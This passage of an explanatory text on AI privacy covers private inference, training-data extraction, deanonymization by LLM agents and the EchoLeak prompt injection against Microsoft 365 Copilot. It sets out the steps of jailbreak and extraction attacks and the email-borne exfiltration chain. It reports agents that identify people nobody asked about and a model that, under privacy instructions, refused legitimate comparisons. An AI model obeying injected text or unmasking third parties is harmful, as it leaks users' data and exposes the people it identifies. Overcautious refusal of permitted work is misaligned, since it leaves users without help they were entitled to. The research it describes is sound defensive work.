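If the provider secretly adds a line of code that saves every prompt, the fingerprint changes and the user's app should refuse to send anything. This check gives the user evidence beyond the provider's word that a zero data retention (ZDR) policy holds.

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, began offering this protection on 16 September 2026 in Model Vault, its service for business customers, at no extra charge. It uses protected processors from Intel or AMD and Nvidia graphics chips in a similar mode. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud company can see customer data, and that every answer comes with an attestation report. Kerner found it unclear whether the system verifies the machine for each request or only once at startup. Cohere plans to publish the full serving software. Until then, outside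 auditors can confirm which program is running but can't read all of its code to check whether it saves prompts.

According to Miller, OpenAI and Anthropic had both published white papers on private inference before OpenAI said in November that it was testing the technique. Private inference prevents the service operator from reading users' traffic, which also makes it harder to check that traffic for misuse.

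### How the sealed machines failed

Phala sells only TEE-based inference, yet an attacker read its customers' prompts. Miller explains that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so the protection wasn't fully in use. The attacker got in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. An open source developer had already reported similar problems with Phala's production traffic. Miller thinks the TEE should have stopped the attack if it had been used properly.

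At another provider, NEAR AI, an attacker got in even though the hardware worked as intended. The software that served the models had a control route that could turn incoming data into running code, and NEAR had never set the password for it. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker used a second flaw, in NEAR's own proxy, to reach one such route from outside and run malicious code. Attestation does not prevent this, because the certificate shows which program is running and the flaws were part of that program.

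Public source code lets volunteers look for such flaws, and they nearly found the ones used in this attack. The app maker teemoon noted in August that the control routes required no password, and in September that only the proxy blocked outside access to them, but teemoon missed the two flaws the attacker combined. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software underlying several of these services.

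Venice, a company that resells private inference, had a different weakness. The user's app sends a key with each prompt, and the protected machine uses that key to encrypt the answer. But the key traveled outside the encrypted part of the message, where Venice's server could replace it. If an insider at Venice swapped in their own key, the protected machine would encrypt the answer for the insider, who could then read it, and the certificate would still match. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this flaw.

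In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the American digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, question whether TEEs on company servers solve the problem at all. They use encrypted messaging apps such as Signal as their standard. They worry less about AI features that run entirely on the user's phone than about those that need a company's server.

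By that standard, using a TEE still requires a good deal of trust. The user has to trust the chip maker, because anyone who obtained its signing keys could produce a false certificate. The user also has to trust that the published code has no serious flaws and that their own app checks the certificate before sending the prompt.

### Computing on encrypted data

With *fully homomorphic encryption*, users don't need to trust the server's chips with the prompt, because the server never decrypts it. Belfort offers a chat assistant, Bel-0, that works this way and runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. The user's device encrypts the question, the server computes on the encrypted text, and only the user can read the answer.

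The toll company in PrETP could add up sealed prices without opening them. A language model needs multiplication as well, and a toy scheme shows how both can work. Let the user's secret key be 101. To encrypt a 0 or a 1, the user adds it to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. Two encryptions of 1 might be:

712 = 7 × 101 + 4 + 1

508 = 5 × 101 + 2 + 1

The server doesn't have the key, but it can multiply the two numbers and send back 361,696. The user divides by 101 and gets a remainder of 15. An odd remainder means 1, which is correct, since 1 × 1 = 1. If the server adds the numbers instead, it gets 1,220, which leaves a remainder of 8. An even remainder means 0, which is also correct, since 1 + 1 = 0 in single-bit arithmetic. These two operations are enough to build any computation, including a language model.

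The remainders grow during the computation. Here 5 and 3 became 15, and once a remainder passes 101, the user can no longer recover the right answer. Real schemes use far larger numbers and must keep the errors under control throughout the computation, which makes them much slower than ordinary computing.

Bel-0's users still have to trust the code that encrypts their questions. The code runs in their browser but comes from Belfort's website, so an altered version could send a question unencrypted. On the site, Belfort suggests questions about lab results and client portfolios, but also calls Bel-0 a research preview and tells visitors not to enter real sensitive data.

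For now, the closest equivalent to the toll box is a model that runs on the user's own computer. Free programs such as Ollama can run open models there, so the prompt never has to leave the machine. The cheapest complete computer Dragos lists for this is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950. According to anoni.net, Dragos thinks most teams should run their own models only for their most sensitive work.

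## Training data recovered from an aligned chat model

Running a model on your own computer keeps your prompts private, but it doesn't protect the people whose words are in the model's training data. Developers train language models on trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) from the web. According to *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), that text includes millions of pieces of personal information, and many training datasets don't document it. A model can later repeat some of this text to a stranger.

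### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

*Memorization* means that a model's weights store a piece of training text in some form, as Cooper (2026) explains in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. *Extraction* occurs when the model reproduces memorized text in its output. A model can memorize text that nobody manages to extract.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, give a formal definition. Write X for the training set and Gen(p) for the model's output when it receives the prompt p. A text x in X is *extractably memorized* if an adversary who can't see X can construct a prompt p such that

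Gen(p) = x

Suppose X includes a choir's web page with the line "For tickets, call Ana Ruiz at 555-0142 after six." The line meets the definition if a stranger who has never seen the page finds a prompt that makes the model print it. A tester who has the page can run an easier check by giving the model the words up to "Ana Ruiz at" and seeing whether it completes the line. Nasr and colleagues call text that passes this check *discoverably memorized*.

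A short match proves little, because a good model can guess common phrases. Nasr and colleagues therefore count only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, so Ana's line would be too short to count by itself. They chose this threshold by comparing new articles with older training data, where they found no accidental overlap longer than 25 tokens, and doubling that number to be safe.

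In *membership inference*, an attacker tries to determine only whether a particular record was in the training set. The answer can be sensitive even if the model never outputs the text, for example if everyone in the training set was a patient at one clinic. The attacker measures how well the model predicts the record and compares the result with those from models trained with and without it.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models to test one of the strongest membership inference attacks. They scored it by how often it ranked a random member of the training set above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the attack scored below 0.7. They found no correlation between how easily an attacker could extract a text and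 how easily the attack could identify it as a member, so a model that passes one test may still fail the other.

### The ChatGPT experiment of 2023

Nasr and colleagues began with a standard attack on the model then behind ChatGPT, asking it to continue random snippets of text. The model seemed to have memorized almost nothing, since only 0.02 percent of the 50 million tokens it produced belonged to a copied passage of 50 tokens or more. For a related OpenAI model without the conversational training, the figure was about 0.85 percent.

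They then found a type of repetitive request that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce text resembling raw web pages. Much of it was nonsense, but some was training data. To check, they searched for each output in nine terabytes of public web text. For $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. They estimate that a larger budget could recover about a gigabyte, assuming ChatGPT behaves like a smaller model they had studied in more depth.

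The team also checked 15,000 of the outputs for personal details such as phone numbers, email addresses and birthdays, and found that 16.9 percent contained details that also appeared in the web text. The attack produced these outputs, so the figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary conversation would reveal such details.

For the last test, they took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted and gave ChatGPT all but the final 50 tokens of each. It completed 3.5 percent of them, while the sister model completed 75 percent. ChatGPT had already produced every one of these passages, so the text was still in its weights, and the conversational training had changed which prompts brought it out. "Chat alignment hides memorization," the researchers wrote in the post *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*. The comparison with the sister model is indirect because OpenAI had not released ChatGPT's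 base model.

The researchers reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published 90 days later. Their post distinguishes the *exploit*, the repetitive request, from the underlying *vulnerability*, the model's memorization of its training data. OpenAI could easily block the request, but the next attacker might use a different one. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes two attacks that undo a model's alignment and recover thousands of training examples from commercial models. Rando also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further on new examples) through OpenAI's public service, and Cooper reports that the altered model produced pieces of *New York Times* articles.

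### Whole books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 14 models that anyone can download had memorized text from 200 books. Cooper and colleagues moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This probability is the product of the 50 tokens' individual probabilities, so it falls quickly as they drop below 100 percent. If the model gives each correct token a 90 percent chance, the chance of the whole passage is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. At 99 percent per token, it is about 61 percent.

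Most of the models had memorized little of most books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *1984* and the first Harry Potter book almost entirely. Given the first few words of the Harry Potter book, it reproduced a nearly perfect copy.

Those models had no conversational training or safeguards. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried four commercial models that had both. They supplied the opening of a book, asked the model to continue it, and kept asking. These were their best results for *Harry Potter*:

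| Model | Needed a jailbreak | Share of book recovered | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table does not rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The team counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words, which makes coincidence very unlikely. As a control, they tried a novel published after all four models had finished training, and the method failed at the first step, as it should. Most attempts recovered 10 percent of the book or less, even though the team mostly chose books that Llama was known to have memorized.

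Researchers disagree about how much more training data fine-tuning can recover. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90 percent of some books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper accepts the longest copied passages, which run to hundreds of words, but rejects the percentages because they count matches as short as five words and because the prompts contained detailed summaries that may have given away some of the wording.

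Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured how misleading short matches can be. They gave a model passages from Wikipedia and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did for 7.5 percent of passages from its training data and 1.8 percent of similar passages written later. About a quarter of the apparent memorization was therefore ordinary predictability. Cooper has a stake in this dispute, having helped write most of the competing book studies, but the model's training data is public, so others can repeat the test.

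The same comparison can reveal memorized text that nobody could extract in practice. For some books, Llama's chance of producing a 50-token passage can be as low as one in 10^27 and still be too high to explain without memorization. Cooper and colleagues therefore use "extractable memorization" only for text that the comparison shows was memorized and that a realistic number of prompts would almost certainly produce.

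### The newest measurements for personal data

Phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, so it is harder to tell whether a model memorized them or guessed them. A model that gives Maria Rossi's address as maria.rossi@gmail.com may never have seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three models in 32 languages and scored how much of each correct answer was already in the prompt, from 0 to 1. For the largest model, the score averaged 0.90 for email addresses it completed correctly and 0.50 for those it missed. When they kept only prompts that revealed little of the answer, recovery fell almost to zero. They conclude that earlier studies greatly overestimated the risk.

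Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, avoided much of this problem by removing addresses that follow common patterns. They asked for the addresses of 200 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose email a US regulator made public. Over repeated attempts, the large open model DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 31 correctly. They then trained it further on about a thousand factual questions that contained no personal data, after which it gave 74. It never produced any of the made-up addresses they had assigned to 100 fictional employees, so it had not just become better at guessing.

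The two results are compatible. Luo and colleagues' largest model has 13 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for DeepSeek-V3.1. The smallest model Zhang and Mireshghallah tested, which has 8 billion, produced only one of the 200 addresses before the extra training. Their evidence is limited because it comes from a single, widely copied set of emails and because they report each model at the point in training where it leaked most.

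Chatbots can also leak a company's own records. In *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots* (2026), researchers extracted phone numbers and other details from customer-service bots they had fine-tuned on customer dialogues. Up to 67 percent of the details the attack returned were genuine when the researchers supplied no context, and up to 100 percent were genuine when they supplied part of a customer's record.

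### A harm without a wrong goal

A threat model for Ana Ruiz is easy to write. She is the protected party, and the adversary is anyone with an account and a few hundred dollars. The attack surface includes every prompt, the developer's fine-tuning service if it sells one, and the weights if the model is open. Without having been asked, Ana has to trust that the developer kept her number out of the training set or made the model unable to repeat it.

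An alignment researcher would ask what the model was trying to do and for whom. In the 2023 attack, ChatGPT had fallen back on predicting web text and was not pursuing any goal that its principals would object to. The attacker was one of those principals and got what they asked for. A developer that never tests for leaks may be content too. Ana is a third party who may never have used a chatbot, so Christiano's definition covers her only if a principal cares about her.

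A model with good values might decline to give her phone number to a nosy neighbor who asks for it. Those values would not have helped against the repetitive request, which worked because the model stopped behaving like an assistant. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate the probability the model assigns to each possible phone number, without asking the model to do anything.

The threat model can make the leak look worse than it is. Nasr and colleagues could confirm a match only if the text was already public, so their experiment shows that ChatGPT republished information, not that it revealed secrets. Republishing still matters if Ana has since taken the page down. The danger is greater when a developer trains on text that was never public, such as customer-service records.

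### Could better training remove it?

An alignment researcher could reply that OpenAI never intended ChatGPT to print strangers' phone numbers. On this view, the leak is an unintended behavior like any other, and better training can remove it.

Google researchers report in *VaultGemma* (2025) that measured memorization has fallen with successive versions of Gemma, the company's family of open models, and they credit changes in the models' design and training. But the conversational training that made ChatGPT look safe only hid the memorized text. Zhang and Mireshghallah also found that harmless later training can make memorized addresses recoverable again. DeepSeek refused 8.78 percent of their requests both before and after that training, so a developer who checked only the refusal rate would have missed the change.

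So the reply holds for training that changes what the weights store, but not for training that only changes how the model answers. To tell which kind they have, developers need a threat model, which means deciding whether the attacker can only send prompts, can retry thousands of times, can fine-tune the model or has the weights.

### What each defense guarantees

Refusal training stops many people who simply ask, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will always refuse. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the identical one. If a model refuses 99 percent of the time and each try is independent, someone who asks 300 times has about a 95 percent chance of getting an answer.

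An *output filter* compares the model's answer with a list of protected text and blocks any match. It can guarantee that users of a hosted service never receive an exact copy of anything on the list. But in a 2022 experiment summarized in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), Ippolito and colleagues asked for memorized information in a slightly different style and got it past a filter that blocked every exact copy. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds substantially more memorization when nearly exact copies are counted than when only exact ones are. Anyone who downloads an open model can also run it without the filter.

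*Deduplication* removes repeated text from the training data, since models memorize repeated text more easily. It changes the weights, so it can help even against someone who has them, but it doesn't guarantee protection for any particular person. Nasr and colleagues compared two versions of the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia, one of them trained on deduplicated data. They estimated that about 6.76 million passages could be extracted from each, and attributed the lack of improvement to the coarse method of deduplication. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that the number of times a personal detail appeared poorly predicted whether the model memorized it. Ana's number might therefore leak even if it appeared only once.

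*Differential privacy* is the only one of the four with a mathematical guarantee about what the model can reveal. During training, the developer limits how much any one piece of text can change the weights, and adds random noise. Let M be this training process, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one piece of text. Then for any set S of possible finished models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

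Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. *VaultGemma*, a Gemma model with one billion parameters, has ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. Suppose an attack on a model trained without Ana's page would produce her number by luck in one training run in a million. Since e² is about 7.4, the same attack on a model trained with her page would succeed in at most about 7.4 runs in a million. This bound holds for every prompt, for fine-tuning on other data, and for an attacker who has the weights. Google tested the model on about a million training samples and detected no memorization.

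However, the guarantee covers a single sequence of 1,024 tokens rather than a person. Google's training mix could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If Ana's number appeared in seven sequences, the factor would rise from e² to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. One in a million times 1.2 million is more than 1, so in this example the formula would no longer set any limit on the probability.

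Differential privacy also made the model less capable. VaultGemma scored 11 percent on a trivia test where an ordinary Gemma model of the same size scored 40, and Google compares its overall usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. A developer can instead limit differential privacy to fine-tuning, which takes less compute, but this protects only the fine-tuning data, and anything the model memorized earlier can still leak.

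None of the four defenses protects Ana from the developer, which still has the original web page. They also wouldn't stop a model from using the way she writes to guess where she lives, since it could do that even if her address weren't in the training data.

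## Personal facts inferred from ordinary text

*Attribute inference* means working out a personal fact, such as someone's city or income, from text that doesn't state it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains online about always getting stuck at one intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". Hook turns are a traffic maneuver found mainly in Melbourne, and GPT-4 guessed the city. *Deanonymization* goes further and works out who wrote an anonymous text, or which accounts belong to the same person.

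### Eight facts about 520 Reddit users

Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich sampled 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. Two of the researchers read the comments and recorded what they could work out about each writer's age, sex, location, birthplace, education, occupation, income and relationship status. Unlike the nine models tested, these two researchers could use a search engine and see which Reddit community each comment came from.

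GPT-4 did best. Its first guess matched the human label 85.5 percent of the time, and one of its top three guesses matched 95.2 percent. It scored 97.8 percent on sex, 86.2 percent on location and 62.5 percent on income. Nobody checked the labels with the Reddit users, so these figures measure agreement with careful human readers, who can also be wrong.

The labeling took 112 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour. GPT-4 took 27.5 minutes and cost about $20, making it roughly 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper. The speed comparison favors GPT-4, because it ran eight requests in parallel against one person working alone. Running requests in parallel doesn't affect the cost comparison, which works out to about 4 cents a profile for GPT-4 and $4.33 for a person.

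Larger models within a family tend to score higher. Llama 2 scored 51 percent with 7 billion parameters and 66 percent with 70 billion. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) finds the same general trend in newer families, but also that a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size does not reliably predict scores across families.

Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the comments and found that they had done so only for a few widely copied items, such as jokes and web addresses. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, argue that privacy researchers have paid too much attention to memorization. They classified 1,322 papers on AI privacy from 2016 to 2025. About 92 percent dealt with leaks of training data or with providers exposing users' chats, 5.8 percent with attribute inference, and 0.2 percent with models that gather scattered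 public facts about someone, such as the name of a pet cat, which might answer a security question.

That imbalance exists partly because the count starts years before chatbots made it easy to infer personal facts from text. Mireshghallah and Li also call exact repetition of pretraining text an overrated threat. Cooper and colleagues extracted nearly complete novels, which is evidence against the strongest version of that claim, though a famous novel probably appears online far more often than a private person's phone number.

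### Putting a name to an account

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent a description of an anonymous account and let it search the web for the owner. So that they could check the agent's answers, they chose 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers.

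The attack is scored on precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right. *Recall* is the share of all findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. Suppose there are ten anonymous accounts, all with findable owners, and an attacker names the owners of five and gets four right. Precision is 4/5, or 80 percent, and recall is 4/10, or 40 percent. If the attacker named only the two owners they were surest of and got both right, precision would rise to 100 percent, but recall would fall to 20 percent.

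The agent named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly. Its precision was 90 percent (226/251) and its recall was 67 percent (226/338). Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

For larger tests, Lermen and colleagues replaced the agent with a fixed procedure:

1. A language model extracts identifying details from each account's posts.
2. A search program finds the candidates whose details are most similar.
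3. A stronger model compares the best candidates and picks one, or none.
4. The attacker ranks the matches by confidence and keeps only the surest.

They compared this with a method adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings. The table shows the attacker's recall at 99 percent precision.

| Task | Candidates | Language models | Older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a LinkedIn profile to a Hacker News account | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
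| Match a user's posts in different Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Match a user's older and newer Reddit comments | 10,000 | about a third | close to 0% |

In the film test, users who had mentioned more films in both places were much easier to find. At 90 percent precision, recall was 3.1 percent for users with one such film and 48.1 percent for those with ten or more.

These tests probably overstate the danger to someone who is trying to hide. People who link to their LinkedIn pages aren't hiding, and two halves of one account resemble each other more than a main account resembles a secret one.

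### When most accounts have no match

In the tests above, every account had a match somewhere among the candidates. A real attacker will often search for people who aren't there. Let π be the share of accounts that have a match, R the recall, M the share of matchable accounts that get a wrong name, and F the share of unmatchable accounts that get any name. Then

Precision = πR / (πR + πM + (1 − π)F)

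If R is 50 percent, M is 5 percent and F is 1 percent, precision is 0.50/0.55, or 91 percent, when every account has a match. When only one account in a hundred has a match, precision falls to 32 percent, so most of the attacker's identifications are wrong.

Lermen and colleagues report that their attack still reaches 9 percent recall at 90 percent precision when only one account in 10,000 has a match. That requires the false-alarm rate, F, to be at most about one in a million. They tested only 5,000 unmatchable accounts, so the attack must have raised no false alarms among them. But if F were actually one in 5,000, precision would be about 4 percent, and a test of that size would still show no false alarms 37 percent of the time. The evidence for the result on very rare matches is much weaker than for the results in the table.

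### Later results

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI, 125 of them with scientists, after removing names and other identifiers. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific scientific works. Lermen and colleagues then identified nine of 33 scientists, as far as they could verify by hand. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent.

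Because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, Wen and Li also built a test with known answers. They generated 822 artificial interviews from public information about real people who had answered questions about themselves on Reddit. The five best model setups each identified the person behind about 48 percent of the interviews. Without web search, three models identified 15 to 28 percent from what they had learned in training. Neither the 48 percent nor the 3.4 percent measures the risk for an ordinary person, because everyone in this test had a public web page and the 3.4 percent counts only matches that the researchers could verify.

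The company that runs the chatbot could also identify users. Some users send their prompts through a proxy that hides their account details from the company. According to *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), an attacker who compares the text itself could still re-identify at least one conversation for 50 to 75 percent of users in one public collection of AI conversations, and for about 10 percent in another. That attacker also accepts 10 percent of false matches, which would produce many wrong names on a service with millions of users.

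### How lower cost can create a harm

Lermen and colleagues argue that the models make investigation take little effort. They don't claim that the models notice clues a skilled investigator would miss. Pseudonymous users had long relied on "practical obscurity", meaning that someone could work out who they were but would rarely find it worth the effort.

Let c be the cost of investigating one account, p the chance of success, and v the value of a correct name to the attacker. The attack pays when

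p · v > c

If an investigator charges $100 per attempt to identify a forum user and succeeds half the time, a scammer profits only when a name is worth more than $200. Few forum users are worth that much. If an agent does the same job for $2 with the same success rate, any name worth more than $4 is profitable, and the scammer can work through the whole forum. People who were safe because nobody would bother with them become targets, even though the scammer has learned no new technique.

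Cheap tools also help the people being investigated, who can ask a model what a draft comment reveals before posting it. This does little to protect comments from ten years ago that other people have already copied. The experiments measure what an attack would cost, but they don't show how many people are carrying one out.

### Contextual integrity

Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, offers an explanation of how this can violate privacy even though every comment was public. She argues that each social setting has norms about what information people may gather and pass on, and that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. On this view, surveillance in public places can violate privacy even if it records only things that anyone present could see.

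As Mireshghallah and Li summarize the theory, a flow has five parts: the sender, the person the information is about, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms under which it is shared. A patient tells her doctor that she is depressed, and the doctor tells a specialist in order to treat her. If the doctor tells the patient's employer instead, the information is the same, but the recipient and the terms have changed.

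Suppose a woman writes about fertility treatment in a support forum, mentions her train line in a neighborhood group, and describes her job in a programming forum, using a different pseudonym in each. Her manager has an agent link the three accounts. She wrote about the treatment so that she and other patients could support each other, but her manager is reading it while deciding on a promotion. This is a violation by Nissenbaum's standard, even though every post was public.

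The theory is harder to apply when people disagree about the norms. A reporter who unmasks a government minister's anonymous account also breaks the forum's expectations, but many people would defend the reporter. The theory is also hard to apply to inferred facts. If a model deduces an illness the writer never mentioned to anyone, it isn't clear who the sender was. One answer is to judge the new flow, from the model to the person who asked, by the norms of the place where the clues came from.

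### The profiler and the helpful answer

In a threat model for this case, the writer is the person to protect. The adversary is anyone who profiles the writer, such as a stalker, an employer or a government, and needs only a few dollars and an internet connection. The attack surface is everything the writer has ever posted, under any name. The old trust assumption was that nobody would spend the time to profile the writer, but the falling cost of profiling has undermined it.

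An alignment researcher sees a user asking for help and a model providing it. A request to work out who wrote some comments could come from a moderator tracing a banned user or from a man looking for his ex-wife. The model can't observe the user's purpose, and by Christiano's definition it is aligned with the user in both cases. The person who wrote the comments is a third party. A model with good values might refuse if the request revealed a bad purpose, but an attacker can split the job into summarizing, searching and ranking, which each look harmless. For this reason, Lermen and colleagues doubt that AI companies can detect and block such attacks.

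Asking what the model was supposed to do reveals a problem that a list of attackers can miss. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents two small tables of invented people, one of them anonymized, with exactly one person in both. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Depending on the kind of data, Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 14 to 16 of 20 cases, and GPT-5 did so in zero to five. The user hadn't asked the agents to identify anyone, so there was no attacker to put in the threat model.

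### Refusals and privacy instructions

The safety benchmark *UniSAFE* (2026) lists linking pseudonyms to real identities among the things a model should not do, but models have often done it. In the 2023 study, Google's models refused 10.7 percent of requests to infer personal facts, Anthropic's refused 2.8 percent, and Meta's refused none. Many of Google's refusals involved comments on sensitive topics such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different filter. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, asked three newer models to identify interviewees, and none refused.

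Explicit privacy instructions work better, but they also lower task performance by an amount that depends on the model. When the user named a target, Ko and colleagues' instructions cut GPT-5's success at finding that person from 85 to 2 percent and its score on the assigned task from 87 to 82 percent. Claude 4.5's success fell from 98 to 3 percent, but its task score fell from 99 to 45 percent because it also refused legitimate comparisons.

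Wen and Li found that such instructions reduced correct identifications from 75.1 to 21.6 percent. However, in 37 percent of the answers that withheld the name, the agent had retrieved it during its search, so anyone who could read the search results would have it. The instructions also offer no protection if the attacker can remove them. Two of Wen and Li's five best setups used open models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which an attacker can run with any instructions they like.

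### Anonymizing the text

Ordinary anonymization software removes names, places and dates. It would delete "Melbourne" but could easily leave "hook turn", a driving maneuver associated with the city. When Staab and colleagues ran such a tool from Microsoft on the Reddit comments, GPT-4's accuracy on location fell only from 86 to 55 percent. The tool helped most with facts that people had stated almost outright, where accuracy dropped from 85.0 to 43.9 percent. For the facts that human readers found hardest to infer, accuracy dropped only from 69.2 to 61.5 percent.

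Better methods use a language model to look for clues of that kind. AURA, a system built by Li and colleagues, first has an agent with web search list the details that could identify the speaker. It then masks those details, writes several possible replacements, and chooses the version that reveals least, breaking ties in favor of the one that keeps the most useful content. Li and colleagues tested it on 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection that an earlier attack had linked to particular people. After a standard tool removed names, three attacking models could still identify 26 to 40 of the 53 speakers. An earlier language-model anonymizer by Staab and colleagues reduced this to 10 to 12, and AURA reduced it to between 0 and 7.

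AURA's rewritten interviews kept 72 to 76 percent of the information the team thought a researcher might need. The sample is small, the team was testing its own system, and stronger attackers may do better. Rewriting also has to happen before publication, so Anthropic could have done it for its interviews, but a Reddit user can't do it for comments others have already saved.

### Testing whether models respect context

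An assistant with access to someone's private information needs to judge what each recipient should learn. Mireshghallah and Li cite a 2023 test in which GPT-4 inappropriately revealed private information 39 percent of the time and ChatGPT did so 57 percent of the time. Both models are now old, and a test of what a model reveals outright can miss what it hints at.

*InferPriv* (2026) tests whether a message that an assistant sends for its user hints at the user's private attributes. A second model sees only the message and gets at most three guesses at those attributes. For example, an assistant might write to a colleague that its user can't meet on Monday, Wednesday or Friday mornings and tires easily afterward. The message never mentions kidney disease, but a reader who knows the usual dialysis schedule might guess it. Guessing a practical detail, such as that the user is busy on those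 mornings, doesn't count as correct, because the test measures whether the model can infer the private fact behind it.

Whether such a hint is a failure depends on who receives the message. The colleague needs only the free times, while a doctor arranging an appointment may need to know about the dialysis.

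## An email assistant that obeys a stranger's message

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that searches an employee's emails, chats and files to answer questions about work. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak what it had read by sending the employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) calls it the first *zero-click* prompt injection against an AI product in use, meaning the victim doesn't have to click anything. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, fixed in July 2024, that worked only if the user clicked a link.

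### How the data got out

The attacker needed only an employee's email address. They had no account at the company and couldn't ask Copilot anything, but Copilot could read whatever the employee could read. In outline, the attack worked like this:

1. The outsider sends an email that looks like an ordinary business request to the employee. The wording gets it past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions.
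2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot searches for relevant material and retrieves the outsider's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the email and adds an image link to its answer, with confidential text inside the link's web address. Another filter should remove outside links, but it misses this one because of its format.
4. The employee's app tries to load the image automatically. The app blocks unknown websites, but it allows a Microsoft Teams service that will fetch any address it receives. That service contacts the attacker's server and so delivers the confidential text.

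The employee would have seen nothing worse than what looked like a broken image.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim Security published it on 11 June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The paper also describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that worked when a user had connected the agent to Gmail. In that attack, the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

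### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program like Copilot in this attack a *confused deputy*. It has authority, and someone without that authority gets the program to use it for them. A night porter with keys to every office in a building would make the same mistake if a visitor without keys left a note asking for a folder from one of the offices and the porter brought it to them.

Ordinary access controls don't catch this, because the employee was allowed to open every file that Copilot opened. Microsoft (2025) says such attacks rely on the application having the same access permissions as the user. The Teams service was arguably a confused deputy too, because the employee's app trusted it and the attacker used that trust to reach a server the app would otherwise have blocked.

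Whatever made the model comply, an engineer would limit what Copilot is allowed to do while it handles an outsider's text, or close the routes by which data can leave. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft has since made such changes, including stripping certain links and images from external content.

### Following the wrong party

An alignment researcher would start with Copilot's principals, who are the employee, her employer and Microsoft. The outsider is not one of them, but Copilot did what the outsider wanted.

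As with the imaginary mail assistant, this could be a mistake or a failure to try to do what the employee wants. A researcher could test which it is by clearly labeling the email as coming from an outsider and checking whether Copilot still obeys.

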